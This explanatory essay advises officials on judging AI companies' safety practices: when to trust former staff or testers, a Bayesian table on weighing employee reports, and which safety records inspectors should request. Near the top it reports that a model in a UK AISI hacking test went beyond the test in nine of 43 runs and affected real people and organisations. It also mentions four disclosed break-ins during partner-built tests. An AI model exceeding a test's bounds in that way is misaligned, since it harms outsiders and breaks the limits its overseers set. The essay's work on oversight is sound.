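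Former staff are a poor source on how a new model behaves, and testers with access to it are the best. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

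Personal experience is a poor way to estimate a rate like this. Someone who had watched three of these runs would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong, and could then have left the company and honestly told a minister that the model followed its instructions.

The 21% also has to be interpreted carefully, because the institute had deliberately left the internet connected, which it no longer does in such tests, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that ordinary customers get. Former lab staff are useful for this, as are experienced testers who never worked at a lab. The institute had reported the behaviour on 4 August. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic published its analysis alongside a separate report from the institute, so officials could compare two interpretations of the same episode.

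If testers have no access, an official should ask the company directly and then ask independent researchers whether the answer fits the public evidence.

### How does the company treat bad safety news?

Here a former employee is often the best source, because the answer changes slowly and current staff have the most to lose by giving it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that managers at a company overrule safety staff, and asks both a current employee sent by the company and a former employee who left unhappy. The probabilities in the table are guesses.

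| What the official hears | Chance of hearing it if managers overrule safety staff | Chance if they don't | Official's new estimate that they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current employee reports no problem | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Current employee admits a problem | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Unhappy leaver reports a problem | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Unhappy leaver reports no problem | 10% | 70% | 13% |

The company's reassurance barely changes the estimate, because the employee would probably have given it whether or not it was true. The leaver's complaint changes it a lot, even with the table's assumption that nearly a third of unhappy leavers would complain without good reason. An unhappy leaver's report that managers listened is the most informative answer.

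Officials should do more than collect complaints. After asking a former employee about a particular launch, they should ask a current employee the same questions, without naming the former one, and request the dated record from an auditor or the company.

Testers see how a company handles the faults they report, but not how it handles those it finds itself. Few staff leave Anthropic, and those who do seldom advise governments, so METR's embedded team is probably a better source on the company than former staff. If Anthropic ended the team's access, officials would have to look for former staff again.

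### Which documents should an inspector demand?

Former staff can help an inspector decide which documents to request, but the documents should supply the evidence. An inspector who requests everything will receive too much to read. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, the first scan flagged 9.2 million for a closer look. Reading those at one a minute would take a person about 85 years of full-time work. Anthropic used Claude to review them, but an inspector investigating Claude might not want to rely on it.

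An inspector could start with the headings of Anthropic's risk report, which cover the review a model goes through before its first internal use, tests of how well the company's monitoring works, the isolation of models during training, and the security of the files that contain a model. The inspector could then ask for the dated records behind each section, including earlier drafts of the conclusions.

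A former employee could then suggest what the headings leave out. Staff may have argued about a launch in a chat channel and recorded only the outcome in the official review. An outside contractor may hold its own logs of a test. All four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened in tests built by the same partner, so anyone who knew that would have had an obvious reason to request the partner's records.

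A former employee's knowledge of where the records are will go out of date as the company changes its software and renames its teams. The inspector should therefore ask the company for a current list of its safety records and go through it with the former employee. If a record the former employee remembers isn't on the list, the inspector can ask when the company stopped keeping it and who made that decision.
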